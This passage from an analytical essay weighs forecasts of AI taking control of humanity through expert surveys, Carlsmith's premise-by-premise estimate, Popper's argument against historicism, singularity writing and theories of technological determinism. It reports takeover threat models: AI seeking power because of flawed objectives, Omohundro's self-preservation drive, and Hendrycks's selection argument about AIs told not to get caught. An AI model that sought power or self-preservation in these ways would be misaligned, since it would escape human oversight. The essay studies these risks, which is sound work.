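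For a further question, respondents had to assume that machines can do every task and divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Only 38 per cent put 10 per cent or more on the worst outcome. Having to divide 100 per cent makes people think about the good outcomes as well, which may lower their estimate for the bad one, even though assuming that machines have these abilities might be expected to raise it.

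The 2022 tournament recruited 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest specialists in AI, other dangers or existential risk in general. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then debated with others of their own type, and finally joined mixed groups and revised their forecasts again.

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports that the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, while the AI experts' was 3 per cent. There were few AI experts, and the uncertainty around their median runs from about 0.5 to 10 per cent. The two groups debated for months, with rewards for persuading others, but their estimates hardly converged.

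Track records don't settle who is right either, because two forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree completely about what happens to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, though both had underestimated AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the events of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later.

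None of these figures is the probability of machine control, which could be higher or lower. People could use AI to cause extinction without any machine being in charge. Machines might also rule permanently while keeping people healthy and entertained, and respondents would have to decide for themselves whether that counted as "severe disempowerment".

AI Impacts comes closer with a list of scenarios, including one in which AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce the role of people in making decisions. But it asks how much concern each scenario deserves over the next thirty years, so an answer might reflect how likely someone thinks the scenario is or how bad it would be. In the 2024 wave, fewer than half of respondents thought that this scenario, or the related one of a catastrophe caused by badly set goals, deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83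 per cent for the spread of false information.

Respondents to the 2023 survey also judged whether at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. One trait, "take actions to attain power", might be part of machine control, and it was the only one that the median respondent thought less likely than not.

No survey gives an expert probability for the second of the four steps, that the technologies combine. AI Impacts and the 2026 panel ask about AI rather than convergence, so their estimates can't be used for this step. The tournament treated AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases as separate threats. Bainbridge's survey covered combined technologies, but not who would control them.

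### Who answers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom relied on four surveys that he and the philosopher Vincent Müller carried out in 2012 and 2013. Altogether 170 of 549 people replied, and their combined median gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040. The four groups differed greatly in how much they worried about it. Asked to assume that such machines exist, they gave these average chances of an "existential catastrophe":

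| Group | Replies | Average chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 24% |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 18% |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 6% |

The combined average was 18 per cent, mainly because the two conferences supplied two-thirds of the replies. People who travel to a conference about general intelligence already think the subject important. Had the most-cited researchers been the largest group, the combined figure would have been far lower, without anyone changing an opinion. (Müller and Bostrom did publish the groups separately, so readers could see this.)

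AI Impacts avoids picking a conference by inviting everyone who published in a set of leading venues the year before, but only a tenth replied in the 2024 wave. Suppose 51 per cent of those who replied put the risk at 10 per cent or more, but only 25 per cent of those who did not reply would have done the same. The share for the whole group would then be about 28 per cent.

Some evidence counts against such a large bias. In 2023 the organisers paid participants and revealed little about the survey's content beforehand. Most groups they could compare replied at similar rates. Only about 10 per cent of respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so campaigners did not dominate the sample. But the organisers can't tell from these checks what the people who didn't respond believe.

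The sample probably also under-represents people with inside knowledge, because the companies that build the most advanced models publish less and less in the venues AI Impacts uses. Some staff at these companies are very worried. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 per cent. He is one person, and his job is to look for such dangers. The article's summary also changed "within the next decade" to "this decade", which makes the deadline about six years earlier.

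Researchers who know more about AI safety tend to be more worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts least familiar with the field's basic concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn them. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters because only the first gives outsiders a reason to trust the worried experts more.

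Selection can also work in the other direction, because people who expect AI to be harmful have a reason not to make a career of it. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to benefit the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of American adults. Temperament may matter as well. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, attributes the split between optimists and pessimists to mood, and Fisher and Severini quote him describing himself as "mildly depressed".

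Survey answers may depend more on what respondents have in mind than on who they are. When researchers gave college graduates examples of low-probability events before asking about extinction from AI, the graduates' estimates fell by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers are more used to numbers and would probably change their estimates less, but a method whose results can shift this much doesn't measure a settled belief.

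### Multiplying the steps

Survey respondents usually give a single estimate of the overall risk. In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith instead breaks the risk into six premises about the period up to 2070. He estimates the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | All premises so far |
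|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
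| This ends in the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent, and in 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. The fifth row, at 5.4 per cent, is closer to a probability of machine control than anything in the surveys, because it concerns power rather than death. But it covers only the route in which systems take power because something is wrong with their objectives. It leaves out Kaczynski's route, in which people hand over decisions to machines that work as intended.

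The main benefit of the method is that a critic can say which premise she rejects. But the final figure is sensitive to choices that few people could defend, such as 40 rather than 50 per cent for the third premise. Raising each of the first five premises by ten percentage points gives a result of about 12 per cent, while lowering each by ten points gives about 2 per cent.

The four steps of the convergence argument show why a forecaster has to estimate each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have occurred. If the forecaster instead considers each step separately and gives each an 80 per cent chance, each step fails in twenty of a hundred equally likely futures.

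- If all the steps fail in the same twenty futures, the other eighty contain all four steps, and the chance is 80 per cent.
- If no two steps ever fail in the same future, there are eighty futures with a failure, and the chance is 20 per cent.
- If the steps are independent, the chance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent.

If four steps each have an 80 per cent chance when estimated separately, the chance that all four happen could be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent, depending on how the steps are related. But if 80 per cent is the chance of each step *given that the earlier ones have happened*, the chance of all four is about 41 per cent, because the estimates already account for any dependence between the steps.

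The steps are unlikely to be independent. Better AI would make all of the first three more likely. It might make the fourth less likely if alarmed governments imposed limits, or more likely if companies responded by racing each other.

Forgetting the condition can also make someone count the same doubt several times. Suppose machines can take control along this route only if the other three steps have happened. A forecaster who gives an 80 per cent chance that control will pass this way has already allowed for the chance that the trends stall. If she then multiplies by the chance that the trends continue, she counts that doubt twice.

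Adding a condition can change a forecast substantially. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), superforecasters gave an 8 per cent chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of recent progress in two years. Their estimate rose to 18 per cent for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. If a chain of probabilities already assumes that AI can do this, using 8 per cent for the next step instead of 18 would make the result less than half as large as it should be.

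Yudkowsky argues that long chains of stages tend to produce estimates that are too low, and calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People list many stages and give the later ones too low a probability because they don't fully imagine that the earlier ones have already happened. They also leave out other ways of reaching the same outcome. He cites the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him about even odds at each, and arrived at a chance of roughly 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. Silver may have been unlucky, but a candidate who has cleared four hurdles is evidently strong, and giving him even odds at the fifth doesn't account for that.

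Splitting a forecast into more steps can lower the estimate even when the forecaster has learned nothing new. A forecaster who splits one step with an 80 per cent chance into two halves should give each half about 89 per cent. If she gives each 80 per cent to be cautious, the chance of the whole step falls to 64 per cent. Leaving out other routes to machine control lowers the estimate further. If the four-step chain has a 41 per cent chance, and machines gain control in some other way in a tenth of the remaining cases, the total is about 47 per cent.

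Nate Soares, who reviewed Carlsmith's report and put the risk at 77 per cent or more, objected that the good outcome could be split into steps as well. To keep control, people might have to notice the danger, agree on a remedy, apply it in time and go on applying it. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, they succeed 41 per cent of the time and fail 59 per cent. With the same 80 per cent for each step, machine control looks unlikely when it is the outcome split into steps and likely when human control is, because the other outcome is treated as the default.

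Forecasters still have reason to estimate steps separately rather than trust a whole story, because a vivid story makes its weak links easy to miss. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave a probability more than three times as high, although the combined event can't happen without the suspension. The invasion supplied a reason for suspending relations, which made the suspension easier to picture.

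Convergence forecasts are full of details that make them more believable but less probable. For example, a forecast might say that chips improve, robots use them, companies dismiss their workers and governments come to depend on the machines. A detailed story like this can make an outcome seem too likely, while multiplying probabilities over a long chain of steps can make it seem too unlikely. Carlsmith's method at least lets critics find its mistakes, and an easy way to check it is to list the steps to the opposite outcome as well. If the two lists give very inconsistent probabilities, the estimate is still too uncertain to quote to the nearest per cent.

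### What a probability can justify

A 5 or 10 per cent chance of disaster means disaster probably won't happen. Most of the experts in these surveys would therefore reject a deterministic forecast such as Warwick's prediction of machine rule. Even an estimate of 95 per cent wouldn't prove that disaster will happen, because it would still be a judgement about a situation that has never occurred.

A precaution can be justified at a much lower probability than a prediction. US rules call for airliners to be designed so that each catastrophic failure has a chance of about one in a billion per hour of flight, and nobody takes this as a prediction that the aircraft will crash. The case for a precaution also depends on how bad the outcome would be and on the precaution's cost and other drawbacks. With about 8.2 billion people alive, even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent amounts to an average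 of 31 million deaths. A safety measure that halved that risk for a few billion dollars would be well worth the money on either their estimate or the AI experts'. The disagreement between the two groups becomes important only for measures with a very high cost or other serious drawbacks, such as a long ban that would also delay new medicines.

Nobody can decide which precaution fits until the outcome is clear. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), MIT researchers questioned 272 experts in three anonymous rounds. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, a level that many risk-management frameworks call "intolerable". But a loss of more than $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world's annual output, was enough to count as a catastrophe.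 The centralisation of power was one of the risks that stayed above 10 per cent even with affordable safeguards. It calls for limits on companies and governments, because better off-switches wouldn't help much if the wrong people controlled them.

A probability also does not settle how fast AI should advance. In the 2024 wave, 34 per cent of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future, and 34 per cent said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work. Opinion may have shifted after the incidents of that summer, but the questions also differ, and a person can feel optimistic about fast progress in general and still want the leading companies to slow down.

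Another reason low estimates are a poor argument against precaution, raised in a comment published with Hanania's article, is that some optimistic forecasters may expect governments to restrict the technology before it does serious harm. If a government cited their estimates as a reason not to act, it would remove one of the reasons they were low.

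## Whether the growth of knowledge can be predicted

Forecasts of machine control, and the probabilities experts assign to them, depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that this dependence makes the course of history impossible to predict. If his argument applied to every kind of forecast, neither measured trends nor expert opinion could establish that machines will rule. It applies to fewer kinds of forecast than he claimed, but it does apply to forecasts of who will be in control.

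### Popper's proof

Popper's target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) is historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which people can predict its future course. He found it in Plato, Marx and John Stuart Mill, among others. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he had worked out his main arguments by 1935 but thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In the preface to the 1957 book he claimed to have refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, follows Popper's own summary of the proof:

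1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history, meaning a science of history that predicts as physics does.
5. Historicism aims at such a science, so it collapses.

Anyone who predicts a discovery in full detail has already made it. For example, a chemist who explained in 1900 how penicillin kills bacteria and how to produce it would have discovered antibiotics then.

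Popper also claimed to have a formal proof that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, a computer that tried to predict today the answer it will reach tomorrow would have to do tomorrow's calculation today. If it succeeded, the answer would no longer be something it learns tomorrow. Popper extended this to whole societies. (A much faster machine could perhaps predict human discoveries without breaking the rule, but it still couldn't predict its own.)

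McDonough's example of a failed prediction is Thomas Malthus's forecast of mass starvation, which he based on a comparison of population growth with the food supply. Malthus could not have known how far later discoveries would raise harvests. Population kept growing, as he expected, but the mass starvation did not follow. A forecaster of machine control could make the same mistake by correctly predicting the growth of computing power but failing to foresee a reliable method of keeping machines obedient.

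### Laws, trends and conditions

Popper thought historicists confuse laws with trends. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints the passages in which he explains the difference with the example of a thread. Suppose every thread of a certain kind breaks under any weight above one pound. If someone hangs two pounds on such a thread, it will break. The explanation for the break combines a universal law about all threads of that kind with initial conditions, which are facts about this thread and this weight.

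A law of this type is implicitly conditional. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, "all As are X" means that if anything is an A, then it is X. A statement of a trend describes what has happened in a particular place and period, and the trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. Popper's example is Marx's trend towards an accumulation of the means of production, which Popper would not expect to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. Historicists forget the conditions and treat the trend as a law. Popper calls this a failure of imagination, because they can't picture circumstances in which their favourite trend would stop.

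Moore's law is a trend by this test, despite its name. It continued partly because chip companies kept enlarging their research staffs. The companies also used it as a plan, and *If and Then* (Nordmann 2007) points out that this helped make the forecast come true.

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is a much bolder claim. According to Fisher and Severini, he extends it back to the Big Bang and forward to a time when intelligence saturates the universe, and he calls the singularity humanity's "destiny". Popper objected to laws of history because scientists have to test a law on new cases, and history happens only once. He observed that even the most careful study of one caterpillar would not help anyone predict that it will turn into a butterfly. People know what caterpillars become because they have watched many of them, but nobody has watched another civilisation develop.

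Kurzweil could reply that he offers a mechanism, since each generation of technology supplies the tools for the next. Popper accepts trends that have an explanation, but such trends continue only while certain conditions hold. It is reasonable to predict that computing will keep improving as long as each method has a successor and somebody can pay for it, but this does not make continued improvement inevitable.

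McDonough suggests another way to escape the proof. He thinks it refutes historicists who claim to be scientific, as Marx did, but not Oswald Spengler, who relied on an intuitive sense of destiny in *The Decline of the West*. A believer in the singularity could also rely on intuition, but would then have to give up the graphs as evidence.

According to Fisher and Severini, the systems theorist Graeme Snooks, in a 2020 chapter, accuses Kurzweil and others of unscientific historicism about the singularity because their models can't support their conclusions. This is a fair criticism of anyone who fits a curve to past events and assumes it will continue. It is less effective against Good and Vinge, who offer causes: machines that design better machines, and competition between the people who build them.

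Snooks wants a more dynamic model of the same long history, and one of his books is called *The Laws of History*. He therefore disagrees with Popper, because his criticism implies only that the believers have the wrong theory of history, whereas Popper's implies that no correct theory exists.

Popper does allow conditional predictions. McDonough gives the example of an economist who knows the state of the US economy in January 2016 and predicts that certain tax cuts will bring growth of 2 to 3 per cent over the next twelve months, barring catastrophes. The prediction has explicit conditions and a fairly short time frame.

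Kaczynski's argument about dependence is also conditional, as is Kulveit and colleagues' case for gradual disempowerment, so Popper's proof applies to neither. It does apply to Warwick's 1997 prediction of machine rule, which is unconditional. A conditional forecast may still have little evidence behind it, though. The economist can check her prediction against earlier tax cuts, but there are no earlier cases of a whole society being transferred to machine control.

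### Predicting the pace without the content

People can sometimes predict that they will learn something without knowing what they will learn. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its planners expected to sequence the genome in fifteen years, and they finished in thirteen. But many biologists were badly wrong about what the sequence would contain. A common estimate was 100,000 genes, and the number that code for proteins turned out to be about 20,000.

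Popper's proof concerns the content of future knowledge, so it doesn't rule out predicting how fast knowledge will grow. McDonough explains the proof's second step with Popper's contrast between clocks, which behave regularly, and clouds, which constantly change shape. Popper thought the world was more like a cloud. But clouds are an awkward example for him, because averages in the weather can be predictable even when the details aren't. Anyone can predict that July in London will be warmer than January, even though nobody can predict what shape a cloud will have in an hour. Forecasts of the cost of a technology also rely on averages being predictable.

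The third step is also stronger than the first two justify. Knowledge influences history strongly, but some parts of history depend on it much less than others. Demographers can estimate how many 40-year-olds there will be in 2050, because those people are already alive. Popper's premises imply only that nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on the content of future discoveries.

Another critic, Hudelson, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argued in 1980 that Popper fails to show that laws of social development are impossible or unknowable. The growth of knowledge has causes, such as research budgets and better instruments, and someone who could forecast those might be able to forecast how fast knowledge will grow. Popper's first step is itself a generalisation about history, and his argument depends on it remaining true.

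Some defenders of Marx say that he described tendencies and never claimed they were inevitable. Mises Wire sensibly sets this objection aside, because a mistake about Marx would not affect an argument against everyone who claims to predict the course of history.

Forecasts of pace can support the first of the four steps to machine control, that the trends continue. They also give some support to the third, since faster progress makes it more likely that machines will replace human capacities by a given date. But the fourth step depends on what researchers discover. A forecaster who knew that researchers would make exactly ten major discoveries about AI by 2040 still couldn't tell from that number whether people would stay in control. They may well do so if one of the discoveries is a dependable way to check a machine's goals, but they may not if all ten only make machines more capable.

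This is also a problem for optimists, because anyone who is sure that people will always find a way to control their machines is predicting a discovery too.

A published forecast adds to what people know and can change what they do. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn where their system was weak and repair it before the revolution came. Warnings about AI might work the same way. Fisher and Severini describe the opposite effect, in which companies and states that believe powerful AI is inevitable race to build it first and so bring it about. A forecaster who knew everything about the technology would still have to predict which effect would be stronger.

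### Seeing past the singularity

Vinge described the singularity as a point at which people have to discard their old models of the world. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, which hides whatever happens inside from anyone outside. On this view, people can't foresee what will follow the arrival of superhuman intelligence.

Taken strictly, Vinge's horizon rules out any forecast about the period beyond it, including that machines will be in charge or that people will be extinct. He still concluded that the human era would end. If he meant only that people would no longer be the most intelligent beings on Earth, this follows from the definition of superhuman intelligence and leaves open who governs. A claim that people would lose control, however, is a forecast of the kind his horizon rules out.

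Eden has a similar difficulty. He says that nobody can foresee what comes after the singularity, but he also predicts how such machines would behave. He concludes that the danger lies in machines that are indifferent to people, because hostile ones are highly implausible.

Vinge could answer that only the details beyond the horizon are unpredictable. Yudkowsky supports this view with a well-known argument that a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the grandmaster, but can be almost certain of losing. So it can be possible to predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. But the beginner knows the grandmaster's goal and the rules of the game, and there are records of thousands of similar games, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge of a superhuman mind.

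Incentives could fill part of this gap. A machine can pursue almost any goal better if it keeps running, and Eden cites Omohundro's argument that self-preservation may be a basic drive in AI. Vinge likewise foresaw that firms would compete to automate, though he didn't know what they would make. Physical limits are even more predictable. However clever a machine is, it will need energy, and it won't send a signal faster than light.

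These considerations narrow the range of possible futures, but they don't determine whether machines will control humanity. Firms have an incentive to automate, and people also have an incentive to keep control of what they automate, so a forecaster has to judge which incentive will be stronger.

Fisher and Severini report that in 1983 Vinge was more certain that the singularity would come than of how it would, and that he called the process "not important". But the process matters a great deal to the question of control. Eden finds that writers use "singularity" for two events, the arrival of superintelligent machines and the enhancement of people until they are superintelligent themselves. Without knowing which will happen, a forecaster can't say whether the new rulers will be machines.

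The physicist Eric Chaisson avoids the contradiction by rejecting the idea of a horizon beyond which prediction fails. According to Eden, he accepts that change is accelerating and that superintelligence may emerge, but he denies that there will be a break. He compares galaxies, living things and aircraft by how much energy flows through each gram of them per second. On that cosmic scale, he sees no reason to think the next step more important than earlier ones. His view makes prediction possible again in principle, but it is little help in predicting who will have control, because energy use could rise smoothly while control passed from people to machines.

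### From "if" to "then"

People have to decide how much to prepare for developments that nobody can predict. Nordmann, who drafted the European report on converging technologies, thinks that writers often settle this question with a misleading argument. They start by saying that an improbable development might be possible, then treat it as inevitable and claim that its consequences demand attention now.

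His clearest example concerns ageing. It is reasonable to say that if doctors could make people immortal, society would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. The foreshortened version says that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. It drops the condition that doctors could make people immortal, so nobody has to show that the research could succeed.

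Nordmann also found the slide in the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces. Patients could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the minutes, they might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020, "assuming a similar rate of progress". But two measurements don't determine a rate of progress. Speech at 160 words a minute comes to roughly 6,400 bits a minute on the same scale. Patients would reach that speed in about 2013 if it kept multiplying as it had since 2002, but would need nearly 700 years if it kept rising by the same number of bits each year.

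The forecast for 2020 failed, but progress has been far faster than the straight-line projection. The man with ALS in Card and colleagues' trial averaged 56 words a minute. Nordmann had doubted that any existing trend led from steering a device by concentration to a speech-like communication of thought. He was right that the trend didn't justify the date. His narrower point about thought also holds so far, because the newer implants decode the sounds a person is trying to make, not what the person means.

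Nordmann thinks many of these slips come from confusing what is physically possible, meaning anything the laws of nature permit, with what is technically possible, meaning what people can build. Kurzweil's nanorobots may break no law of physics, but that is very weak evidence that anyone will make one.

He also argues that ethical concern is a scarce resource, which people waste when they debate implausible futures instead of the technologies already changing their lives. He contrasts this with global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, rather than debating the ethics of life under water.

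The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that excluding speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. She called speculation a red herring and argued that the priority should be whatever is most valuable. In her view, an unlikely outcome can deserve preparation if it would be bad enough.

Later events support Roache on at least one of Nordmann's examples. Bostrom had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann accused him of moving from a lack of certainty to equal odds, and called the prospect of such AI by 2050 incredible. But "could well" doesn't mean equal odds. Twenty years later, AI systems prove theorems and have hacked into real companies, and people who waited until the subject was credible before thinking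 about it started late.

Roache's approach works best when someone can estimate a danger's probability. When the danger depends on discoveries nobody can foresee, any estimate may be little better than a guess, and a large enough imagined loss will then justify almost any expense. Nordmann's habit of asking what present research could actually lead to is a useful check on such guesses. Both could support cheap precautions that would be useful anyway, such as keeping enough engineers who can run a power grid without AI.

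### What technical experts can't settle

Engineers know far more than other people about how current AI works. Fisher and Severini argue that this knowledge gives engineers less authority on AI's long-term future than politicians tend to assume, because the main disagreements are about history and how technology changes. Fisher and Severini sort the participants in the debate by what they expect and how much uncertainty they admit.

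| | Expects AI to transform society | Doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong version** | The transformation is inevitable (Vinge, Kurzweil) | Forecasts this long are worthless or a distraction (the philosopher Margaret Boden, the economist Daron Acemoglu) |
| **Weak version** | The transformation is likely if certain conditions hold (Bostrom) | Long forecasts are possible, but the believers use the wrong model (Modis, Snooks) |

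The strong sceptics are the closest to Popper. The weak sceptics, like Kurzweil, look for a pattern in the whole of history, though they disagree with him about its shape.

Bostrom's version is close to the conditional prediction that Popper allows. In 2009 he named two conditions for a "posthuman" future, that technological trends continue and that superintelligence is feasible, and he guaranteed neither. Fisher and Severini suspect that stronger beliefs returned to his later work through the expert surveys he relied on in *Superintelligence*, because singularity thinking was widespread among AI researchers at the time. That is plausible, but they don't show that this thinking influenced the survey responses. Researchers might equally have expected human-level AI because of results in their own laboratories.

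Fisher and Severini identify three questions that everyone in the debate has to answer and that, they say, science can't settle:

1. Is intelligence possible without biology, and could people recognise it?
2. How far ahead does it make sense to forecast?
3. Will growth be exponential or steady, or will it stall?

They are only partly right about the first. A forecast of machine control depends only on whether machines perform well enough, even if they understand nothing, and performance can be measured.

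The second question has no single answer, because the right time frame depends on the decision the forecast is meant to inform. Acemoglu limits his estimates of AI's economic effects to ten years, which is sensible for an economist who wants a defensible number. A government negotiating a treaty or replacing its air traffic system has to think further ahead, even if its forecasts are poor.

On the third question, Fisher and Severini compare the growth of innovations with the growth of bottlenecks, the obstacles that hold innovation back. Progress stalls, stays steady or runs away depending on which grows faster. The comparison is clear in theory but hard to use for prediction, because the innovation that will remove a bottleneck is the kind of knowledge Popper said nobody can have in advance.

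Fisher and Severini conclude that believers face a heavy burden of proof, because they have to defend an answer to each of the three questions. They overstate this burden when they say that anyone who thinks human-level AI is on the horizon must argue that technology will keep growing exponentially. If machines are already close to that level, much slower growth would be enough to reach it.

Sceptics also have to justify their assumptions. Modis treats the S-curve as a natural pattern that fits everything from animal populations to the spread of the internet. Fisher and Severini reply that it suits quantities with a built-in maximum, such as the percentage of people online, but that applying it to the whole of history assumes what Modis is trying to explain. Economists who are sceptical about rapid growth can make a similar mistake. Fisher and Severini cite Bloom and colleagues' finding that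 research productivity halves about every 13 years. Someone who extends that decline for another century is relying on a trend, as Kurzweil does, and has to explain why AI could not change the conditions behind it.

No observation could refute the claim that all growth eventually levels off unless the claim includes a date or a ceiling, even though it sounds more cautious than the claim that progress will accelerate. Modis did name a ceiling for internet use in the United States, so his forecast could be tested, and it was wrong.

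## Whether technology decides what societies do

Deterministic forecasts of machine rule usually rest on technological determinism, some versions of which are much stronger than others. The best version relies on competition between societies, which leaves people much less choice about some technologies than about others.

### Strong and weak determinism

Strong determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. Weak determinism is the view that society also influences technology, but that technical change is the stronger influence.

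The economist Robert Heilbroner defended a weak version of technological determinism in his 1967 essay *Do Machines Make History?* He thought technology develops in a rough sequence, partly because several inventors often reach the same idea at about the same time. He also thought technology partly determines how a society is organized, since a steam-powered mill needs a different workforce from a hand mill. But he limited the claim to a period in which markets had freed technical change and public bodies could barely guide it. If he was right, machines shape history most when institutions are weak, and stronger institutions could reduce their influence.

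The political theorist Langdon Winner described in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) how people adjust their goals to suit the tools they already have. His essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (*Daedalus*, 1980) argues that some designs serve a political purpose. Winner's example was Robert Moses, the New York planner who allegedly built bridges too low for buses to keep people without cars, many of them black, away from the beach. Historians dispute the story. Winner also argued that some technologies require a certain kind of authority, as an atomic bomb needs a strict chain of command whoever owns it.

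If the story about the bridges is true, it counts against determinism, because somebody chose their height. The atomic bomb is better evidence for determinism, but it requires tight human control, and a forecaster of machine rule has to show that humans will lose control.

Critics of determinism reply that society shapes technology. EBSCO's *Technological determinism* gives the simple example of drugs, which companies develop because people want treatments; people don't fall ill because a drug exists. This reply explains why people start developing a technology but not what happens once they have it.

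The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made a better case in 1984 with the history of the bicycle. Young sportsmen of the 1870s found the high-wheeled bicycle thrilling, while many women and older riders found it dangerous. Several designs competed for years, and engineering alone didn't determine which one succeeded. Sportsmen laughed at the air-filled tyre, which was meant to reduce vibration, until riders using it began winning races.

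The bicycle, a favourite example of determinism's critics, shows that people's needs and opinions shape a technology. But competition decided a small part of its history. Races settled the argument about air-filled tyres, and after that a serious racer had little choice about using them.

### Competition between societies

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, based a theory of determinism on this kind of competition. In a 2015 article, he accepted much of the critics' findings but argued that they were looking at the wrong scale. A historian who studies one invention closely sees people making decisions, but over centuries there are patterns that nobody seems to have chosen. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave the example of farming, which spread even though it probably made the typical person less healthy for thousands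 of years.

His mechanism has four steps:

1. A new technology makes new ways of living or fighting possible, and any group can ignore it.
2. One group uses it in a way that brings wealth or military strength.
3. Rival groups have to copy that use or lose resources to the group that adopted it.
4. In the end most surviving groups use the technology, including those that disliked it.

The historian Alex Roland had compared technology to an open door, which people can decide whether to walk through. Dafoe answers that military and economic competition forces them through. (The idea has a Marxist relative. Bertram, in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, had proposed a version of Marx's theory of history in which societies develop under economic and military pressure from their neighbours.)

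This is much better than saying that technology has a will of its own, because it explains how free decisions can add up to a result nobody wanted. There is also some evidence for it in research summarised by PoliSciData, which found that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is more widely spread among states, because competition between them is stronger. But this doesn't show that adoption is unavoidable, since a country that adopts most technologies sooner may still refuse a few.

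Competition leaves little choice when most of these conditions hold:

- The technology gives its user a large advantage *over rivals*, and not just a benefit.
- Rivals can adopt it secretly, so nobody can enforce an agreement to hold back.
- A group that falls behind can't catch up later.
- No government or alliance can protect those who hold back.

Japan's rulers could choose to limit guns for as long as nobody was in a position to punish them for it. In the sixteenth century, Japanese warlords fielded some of the largest gun-armed forces in the world. From the seventeenth century, the Tokugawa rulers, who had beaten their rivals at home and faced few threats from abroad, restricted the making of guns. Historians dispute how far guns disappeared, but Japanese weapons fell well behind European ones. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rearmed within a generation.

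Dafoe's mechanism supports the third of the four steps, because it gives societies a reason to let machines replace human capacities. It gives much less support to the fourth. An army that lost control of its weapons would not be stronger than its rivals, so competition favors keeping control of machines as well as using them. The exception is a loss of control whose harm appears late. If a company gains customers this year by dropping checks on its machines and the harm appears five years later, its rivals may all have copied it by then.

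### Selection among machines

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applies natural selection to the AI systems themselves. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, since companies adapt them to different jobs, build new models from old ones and copy whatever succeeds.

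Hendrycks then argues that selection will favour selfish systems. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second company's AI has more options and will sometimes earn more, so other companies copy it. Managers who haven't had to correct a system for months stop checking it and give it vaguer goals, a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Warwick's argument about a "will to survive" also relied on selection, but Hendrycks explains why owners might fail to stop it.

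The three conditions guarantee only that *some* trait will spread. Hendrycks cites the Price equation, which describes how selection changes a population. If copies are exactly like their originals, it reads

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / w̄

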